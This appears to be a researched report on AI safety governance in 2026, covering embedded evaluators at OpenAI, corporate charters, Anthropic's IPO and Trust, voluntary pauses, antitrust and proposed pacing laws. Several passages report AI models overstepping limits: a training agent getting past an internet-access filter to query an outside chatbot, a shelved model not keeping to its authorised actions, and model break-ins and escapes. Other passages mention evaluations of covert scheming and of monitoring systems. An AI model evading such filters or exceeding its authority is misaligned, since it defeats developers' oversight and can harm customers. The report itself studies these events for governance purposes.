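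In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe the organisations' tasks.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
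| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | METR sets its priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

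Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at a task. METR's access to one reinforcement learning run lets it look for failures that a test of the finished model might miss. But OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

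OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to freely. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, so an employee who knows about a dangerous shortcut may keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, adds that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn about problems that nobody thought to mention in an interview.

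OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a leak could help hackers or rivals. Even so, Mowshowitz is right that the programme falls short of what Sam Altman had promised. He still welcomes it, because all four assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to hire them. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, is harsher and objects that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams.

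A company can also influence an evaluation through the timing of publication. In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if the finding is that a model is too dangerous to release, a long delay could make the report useless, because the company might launch the model in the meantime.

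### Who pays the evaluators, and who can act on their findings

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. METR says it relies mainly on donations, has a small contract from the European AI Office, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) specifies that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

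Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work, by contrast, looks like an ordinary contract to help OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, so it may value its independence. But a firm whose main readers are the developer's own researchers is closer to a consultant than to an auditor.

METR's funding removes the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's auditors, but the companies still choose their evaluators and decide what those evaluators may see. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it never receives a fee. A law that guaranteed access would help more than public funding, which would leave these decisions with the companies. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators.

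An honest report also changes little unless somebody acts on it. Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because the state could punish them. Investors who read that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as before may have considered it good news. In response to the same report, an insurer could raise Anthropic's premium, and a government could require stronger safeguards before the next training run.

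## Company charters and voluntary restraint

A company's directors are the people best placed to act on an evaluator's warning. In most companies they answer to shareholders, who may prefer an early launch. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted charters (a company's founding rules) that let directors put safety first. This works only if the directors want to use that freedom and the company can survive what it gives up by putting safety first.

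### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

Both companies are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's directors must also consider anyone the company's conduct materially affects, according to the prospectus for share buyers cited in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

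Suppose an extra month of testing would benefit society by more than it costs, but would benefit the firm by less than it costs. The directors of an ordinary company could still approve the testing, since American courts rarely second-guess business decisions, but they would have to argue that it served shareholders in the long run. The directors of a public benefit corporation could justify it simply as protecting the public. They could also lawfully reject it, because the law doesn't specify how much weight they must give the public's interests.

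Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. In a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares. Someone harmed by Claude who owns no shares can't sue on this ground, and few shareholders would sue directors for putting profits ahead of other interests. Courts also defer to directors who were well informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a sensible person could approve. The stated purpose therefore allows directors to be careful but does little to require it.

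A company can also give up benefit corporation status, usually by a majority vote of its shareholders. Musk's xAI started as a Nevada benefit corporation and dropped the status in 2024.

### Who appoints the directors

Because the duty is so loose, a company's behaviour depends more on who chooses its directors. According to Fortune (2026), which describes a paper by Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, only three companies have ever given power over investors to guardians of the company's mission. They are OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, an independent board kept responsibility for its social mission, and the board and the owner later fought in court.

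Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the Trust's rules are meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. It doesn't run the company, so trustees who wanted to stop a dangerous release would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

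The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints all of OpenAI's directors and can remove them at any time. It owned about a quarter of the company when this structure took effect in October 2025, so it has more money for charitable work when the company does well. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and a committee of the Foundation can halt a release.

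| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Trust elects a majority | The Foundation appoints all of them |
| The guardian's financial interest | None | A large shareholding |
| Power over a single release | Only through the directors | A safety committee can halt it |
| Who can overrule the guardian | The founders and employees together | No shareholder, but two attorneys general supervise it |

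On paper, the Foundation is the stronger of the two. But when the structure took effect, nearly the same people sat on its board and on the company's, so they would be checking their own decisions. Fried argues that the restructuring doesn't solve the underlying problem. OpenAI's earlier non-profit board also had full legal power when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff, who would have been harder to replace than a chief executive, threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

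The Trust has a different weakness. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the Trust, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could change its powers, and that the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the listing, objects that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could act against stockholders' wishes. It also points out that the company and certain long-standing groups of stockholders, not the trustees, could enforce the Trust's rules.

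*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus, says that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. This answers part of the objection, though not in the Trust's favour. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. A listing could have given control to investors with no interest in the mission, but the company sold the public only Class A shares, which together carry 49.9% of the votes on ordinary matters. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1%, even if Anthropic issues more Class A shares. The seven founders own it through a separate company in which each has one vote, so four of them can presumably decide how to use it.

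Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Employees hold special shares that carry votes on a few matters, allocated almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The founders' share and the employees' special shares eventually expire. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels these shares. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

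An investment fund could buy every Class A share in Anthropic and still lose a vote on how long to spend on testing, whether it wanted less or more. Even under public ownership, then, the founders choose between safety and profit, unless the employees side with the Trust against them.

The founders also have a large financial stake in the company's growth. Financial Express lists 241 to 245 million shares for each of them, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If a delay lowered the share price by 1%, the seven founders would lose about $1.4 billion in total. That may not influence them much, since a person with $20 billion can lose $200 million without living any differently. The trustees, who have no money at stake, can't outvote the founders and employees.

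Investors who can't vote can still refuse to lend or to buy new shares. Bercea's investor guide *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on the final prospectus, reports that Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026. The company raised another $79 billion before fees by selling new shares to the public in November. Together, these sums would pay for a long delay, but not for its commitments of about $900 billion to computing suppliers. To pay those bills, Anthropic needs rapid growth or new capital, and both depend on the market thinking well of its next model. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, finds that companies preparing to list face pressure to keep producing better models to justify their valuations.

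### What Anthropic told investors

Investors can sue a company that misleads them in its prospectus, so Anthropic had a legal reason to be frank. In its filing, the company acknowledges "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warns that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and that the damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, told CBS News that companies usually disclose a wide range of risks before going public, so the length of Anthropic's list proves little.

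In the filing, Anthropic also acknowledges that care could cost shareholders. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes a passage in which the company warns that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. A frontier developer has now stated the first premise of the race to the bottom in a legal document.

Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the filing understates both the danger and what Anthropic would sacrifice to reduce it. In his reading, the core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that has said this will find it hard to stop using its newest models for research when they start to look dangerous. He also reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but won't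 slow development unless the whole industry does.

Axios had expected some investors to discount the stock because of Anthropic's public purpose. But Anthropic set its offer price above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the stock first traded at $111.50. Investors may have admired the purpose, believed that it made customers trust the company, or concluded that it would seldom reduce their returns. The price doesn't show which explanation is right, but the last would be a bad sign for anyone relying on the charter to restrain the company.

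### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The strongest evidence against relying on voluntary restraint comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous. In the original 2023 version, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't keep up with the required safety procedures, regardless of what its competitors did.

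Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, no longer contains this promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could do less safety research and have less influence. The new policy also introduced regular public risk reports, which have since given METR something specific to criticise.

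Most of the race models support the premise that a lone pause achieves much less than a joint one. But the new condition could make pauses very rare. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop if no company has a significant lead, and Yeni Şafak notes that none of the paid AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. The race models predict that companies will take the least care in this situation, when the race is close.

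The change also affects what Anthropic's other promises can achieve. In the model that UChicago Harris summarises, rivals follow a firm's restraint only if its commitment is binding. Anthropic changed its policy openly, but the change showed that the policy was not binding. Its charter didn't prevent this, because directors who must balance several interests can lawfully decide that continuing to compete serves humanity best.

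Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop it first. Mowshowitz replies on thezvi that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong, or why he would then stop.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

However, both companies did stop some work in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

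In September, an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

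Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in August. It later delayed one model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. It also adopted a 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successors. Amodei describes the company's voluntary actions as first steps towards the legislation he wants, which would bind every developer.

OpenAI had strong reasons to act that had nothing to do with its charter. Its pauses followed break-ins and escapes that were already public or soon would be. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, and the company faced several wrongful-death lawsuits, as Fortune notes. An agent that exceeds its authority can also delete a paying customer's files, so an ordinary company might well have held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Meta has no equivalent of the Foundation, but Mark Zuckerberg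 said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Anthropic's August suspension also followed break-ins by its own models. The six-week delay and the 14-day wait are better evidence that Anthropic is willing to give something up, since customers can't see them and no court or regulator had demanded them. Even these may benefit Anthropic by impressing recruits or strengthening its case for laws that would slow its rivals. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes compel its choices in ways that aren't obvious.

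A charter protects directors from shareholders who dislike a precaution, but not from government pressure to drop it. Anthropic restricts the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In early 2026, the US Department of War suggested that it could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make the company remove these limits. According to Bercea, the company's prospectus lists such disputes as a risk to the business.

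### What the restraint cost

Neither company has published what these decisions cost, but their revenue and spending give a rough range. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion from a month before. OpenAI spent about $1.6 billion a week in the third quarter, judging by its revenue and operating loss. Its annualised revenue in November was $50 billion, about $12.5 billion less than it had expected.

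| Decision | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of pretraining (Anthropic) | The new model would have added 5% to revenue | $0.5 billion |
| The same delay | All growth in revenue comes six weeks late | $14 billion over a year |
| 14-day wait (Anthropic) | The new model would speed up research by 20% | 2.3 days of progress per model |
| Two-week training pause (OpenAI) | A quarter of all spending is wasted in that time | $0.8 billion |
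| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | The model would have closed the whole gap in revenue | $1 billion a month |

The range for the six-week delay is wide because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its growth depends on new models. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter. Customers therefore switch to new models quickly, but many would have kept paying for the old model if no new one had come out. During the delay, any chips reserved for the new model could serve customers or run safety research. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, which is about $2 billion every six weeks.

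The estimate for GPT-6.1 Astra is probably too high, because press coverage blamed OpenAI's stagnation on the weak debut of Astra's successor. The 14-day wait would delay progress more if models became much better at research. If a model doubled the speed of the work, each wait would delay progress by seven days.

Even $14 billion is only about a tenth of the cash Anthropic had in mid-2026. Both companies could afford what they did, and a profitable company with founders in control could afford several times as much. Neither company has yet shown that it would accept a delay long enough to lose its place among the leaders, which the 2023 pledge might have required.

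### Whether rivals slowed down too

Rivals kept releasing models while OpenAI held back. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* points out the contrast and notes that the launch followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

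These companies must have begun work on their models long before OpenAI's pauses, so the launches weren't a response to them. But Anthropic benefited from the timing. Its annualised revenue rose by a seventh in October, while OpenAI's stagnated. thezvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available until OpenAI's next release. Some of the gain would have come even without the pauses, since customers might have preferred Opus 5.5 to GPT-6.1 Astra.

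Anthropic's earlier delay in releasing Claude suggests that a company can recover from losing the lead. Anthropic had a working version in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. The delay didn't prevent the race, which started when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but four years later Anthropic had higher revenue than OpenAI.

In the two-lab game, a charter can be effective inside one company and still leave most of the danger in place. Suppose the directors of lab A count a dollar of harm to outsiders as 10 cents of their own. Rushing would earn the lab $26.2 billion but raise outsiders' expected loss by $400 billion, which the directors count as $40 billion, so they choose to be careful whatever lab B does. A's charter doesn't bind B, which still rushes if it cares only about profit. A's caution then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6%, and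 A's chance of winning from a half to a fifth. If B were careful too, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 2%.

In Gan's simulation, too, restraint by one lab in three reduced the danger only about a quarter as much as a rule that bound them all. A careful company can hope that others will copy it to attract the same recruits and customers. But Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable guardian, and their owners can decide to take the market position that a careful company gives up.

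## Rules that bind every competitor

A careful company loses business when its rivals are less careful. A common rule, one that binds every competitor, removes this disadvantage without ending competition. If a rule made both labs careful in the two-lab game, each would still have an even chance of winning the $100 billion, and they could still compete on price, quality and research. Airlines compete this way, although none may skip an inspection.

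A lab whose rival is careful can expect $75.2 billion from rushing and $49 billion from being careful, so someone has to enforce the rule. If a regulator catches half of all offenders, the fine must exceed $52.4 billion to outweigh the $26.2 billion gain from rushing. The power to keep an offender's product off the market is more practical. A 35% chance of losing the whole $75.2 billion would leave a lab with slightly less than it could expect from being careful.

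A common rule can come from an agreement among competing firms, an industry body they set up, or a legislature. The first two need the firms' consent, so they tend to produce only rules that benefit the firms. In the game, both labs would agree not to rush, but they would refuse the further precaution that mainly protects outsiders, which a law could require.

### What competition law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, explains that courts condemn some agreements without examining their effects, including agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide customers or limit output. Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm.

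If AI companies agreed to develop models more slowly, a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output. Holland & Knight doubts that a safety motive would make an agreement lawful if its only purpose was to restrict production. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected such a defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful.

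Companies can already cooperate a good deal without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which the two federal competition agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. The same reasoning could cover reports of faults in AI models or of attempts to misuse them. Discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of research is riskier, because companies compete on these. Any company may still decide on its own to slow down.

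### The request for an exemption

Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared on 12 September 2026. It proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, coordination among companies in democratic countries and, later, coordination with other governments, including China's. Coordination among companies is the part that conflicts with competition law. Holland & Knight gives the example of a shared checkpoint, under which a developer whose model can break into software at a certain rate must pass specified alignment tests before going further. Companies might also limit the computing power they use in training, or their use of AI to improve AI.

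Amodei wrote that the government wouldn't have to join these discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). By October the request had apparently grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

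Most officials and experts who have commented oppose an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety and said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working on it together for several weeks. Hanley and Rao (2026) dismiss the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

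The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects views that competition experts gave in mid-November. Most of them rejected an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because officials can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

The two sides were partly discussing different things. Officials offered reassurance about exchanging safety information, which probably needs no antitrust exemption. A joint slowdown probably would need one, because guidance would not fully protect it. As Mondaq explains, guidance governs only the agencies' own enforcement decisions, although judges may find it persuasive. Customers could still sue, and under American law they could recover three times their losses if the agreement was illegal.

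Some customers sued within a week of the essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots are seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. (SpaceXAI is the new name of Musk's xAI.) They claim that Altman, Musk and Hassabis joined an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing Amodei's proposals on the day he made them, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

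The plaintiffs will have to show that these public statements amounted to an agreement, which may be difficult because the companies continued to launch models afterwards. They may also struggle to prove a loss. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's contracts had held back innovation in search. The judge dismissed their claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. But even a weak lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against discussing release dates with rivals.

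The European Union's competition chief sees competition as a protection against the dangers of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, but in most of the race models, competition makes catastrophes more likely.

Companies that want a common rule can avoid much of the legal risk by asking for a law. American courts generally allow competitors to lobby the government together, and companies that merely obey the same statute are not conspiring.

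### Responsible Care and INPO

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. American manufacturers responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes covering matters such as pollution and accident prevention. Their main trade association required its members to participate, but in the programme's first decade it required no outside checks and did not expel members that fell short.

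*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with those of other chemical firms, allowing for size and type of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. This doesn't prove that the programme slowed their improvement, since firms that join may differ in other ways. But *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and found that the members' plants produced about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity.

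Their results fit the earlier calculation about lax certificates. A careless firm that joined got the same label as a careful one and protected its reputation while doing little. The association later required outside certification.

American nuclear operators were in a similar position after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

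Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO dealt with Peach Bottom, a badly run plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe report on its management, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depends partly on the Commission, which can close a plant when persuasion fails.

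AI companies would find the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) hard to copy. In the 1980s most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate territories at prices set by regulators, so an operator could show its problems to another without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same clients and guard their training methods closely. INPO also had dozens of plants to compare and many ordinary faults to learn from. An AI version would have only five main American developers to compare, so its grades would depend more on the judgment of people who knew one another.

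### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The president called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. In this respect it resembles Responsible Care in its early years more than INPO, although outside auditors might make carelessness easier to notice.

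Gan's objection, that the accord doesn't limit speed, applies even if all six companies keep their word. The first to finish would still win the prize, and in his simulation extra safety research does much less good without a speed limit. The accord could, however, reduce other dangers, such as a model escaping because nobody was monitoring it.

### What Amodei wants the law to require

Amodei's proposals have become stricter over the year. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

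On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains them in detail.

- Developers would assess a model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- A government agency or licensed private body would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control and threats to national security. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release.
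- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Safety research would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop the training or release of models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period is meant to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. By the same calculation used for Anthropic's 14-day wait, a developer would lose 15 days of progress during a 90-day wait if the new model sped up research by 20%, and 45 days if it doubled the speed. The wait would also allow only about four successive models a year to help build the next one, however good they became.

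A developer might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which alone made the model count as much more capable. To prevent this, the law would have to apply to the total improvement since the last wait. Someone would also have to check how engineers used the model inside the company, which an embedded evaluator could do better than a visiting inspector.

Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, perhaps because a company that waited 90 days alone would fall behind, while a law would delay its competitors too. The company's six-week delay of its next model is also short compared with what the law could require, but The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

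For the final principle, Amodei prefers levels of capability to a limit on computing power. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer calculations, so a fixed limit would gradually stop preventing dangerous models. Capability levels also avoid a problem in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where less computing power can make a concentrated industry less safe. But Amodei leaves it to a qualified agency to set the levels, and the agency would also have to decide what counted as a matching improvement in safety.

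thezvi supports the proposals but doubts that compulsory tests and audits would have enough force. Leading companies already test their models before release and let outsiders test them too, so a law that required only this would change little. The power to block training could change much more, if an agency had the expertise and political support to use it.

### Limiting how capable AI may become

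A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement arguing for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that even an AI that shared human aims could be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes these limits as flexible.

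In September, Altman had asked for less. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* reports that he welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but didn't want companies to wait for them. He said OpenAI now wrote a safety case, a reasoned argument that the training would be safe enough, before any reinforcement learning it expected to make a model much more capable.

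A limit on capability would remove the reward for going beyond it, but companies could still race to reach it first. Amodei's waiting period slows each step without setting a point where development should stop. A law could combine the two, but a limit based on human ability would be hard to define because AI already surpasses most people at some tasks and fails at others that they find easy.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports on the bill and says some safety experts think Amodei's plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. A permanent ban would give up any cures such systems might discover. In Jones's calculations, those cures justify far more risk than extra wealth does, so the case for the ban depends on how dangerous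 the systems would be and whether other AI could provide the same cures.

### Whether the leading companies are writing rules for themselves

Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to serve their own interests. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would hurt start-ups. Ferguson has similarly criticized companies that ask for regulations and an exemption together, saying the combination would protect them from new competitors.

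Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine. He objects that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make rivals adopt testing that Anthropic already does. He also thinks embedded evaluators would be weak, because he expects them to apply for jobs at the company if they earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them. Bank supervisors, Amodei's model for these evaluators, have influence because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines.

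The November proposals address some of this. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators and says complying with it shouldn't shield companies from liability. He would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that merely wanted protection would be more likely to ask for immunity from lawsuits and a federal law that overrode the states. The proposed wait is also several times longer than Anthropic's own.

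But a rule that slows every company tends to preserve their current order, and Anthropic is now ahead in revenue. The rule can benefit Anthropic and still be good for the public, as in the two-lab game, where both labs earn more when both are careful. But because Anthropic benefits, it shouldn't decide the details. Legislators could ask independent researchers and smaller rivals to propose the capability levels, and require a waiting period for employees who move between the companies and the regulator, in either direction. They could also refuse the competition-law exemption, which a binding statute would not need.

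Rules can unintentionally protect large companies, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a firm of any size. Suppose audits and reports cost $50 million a year. That would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October, but half the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a few large companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

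Anthropic's June framework would exempt most small companies. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^25 calculations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The same $50 million would be 10% of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, so some companies might try to stay below it. Phasing the rule in with company size would reduce this temptation. The framework could also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, especially as training becomes cheaper. Anthropic therefore proposes reviewing the thresholds at least once a year and eventually basing them on capability.

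### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A rule can also fail by applying to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for use in hospitals, for example. The developer works on the system's safety first, and the specialist then improves it further. They share the revenue from the finished product.

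"The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation" models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. It finds that a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe than no standard at all, because the developer does less when it knows the law will force the specialist to make up the difference. A strong enough standard for both can make the product safer and both companies better off.

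In an invented example, each company earns $10 million per unit of safety work because buyers pay more for a safer product. Each additional unit costs more than the one before. Ten units cost a company $50 million in total, and 16 units cost $128 million.

| Rule | Developer's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
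| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | $150 million | $150 million |
| The specialist must bring the total to 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | $160 million | $32 million |
| The developer must do 12, and the specialist must bring the total to 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 | $168 million | $168 million |

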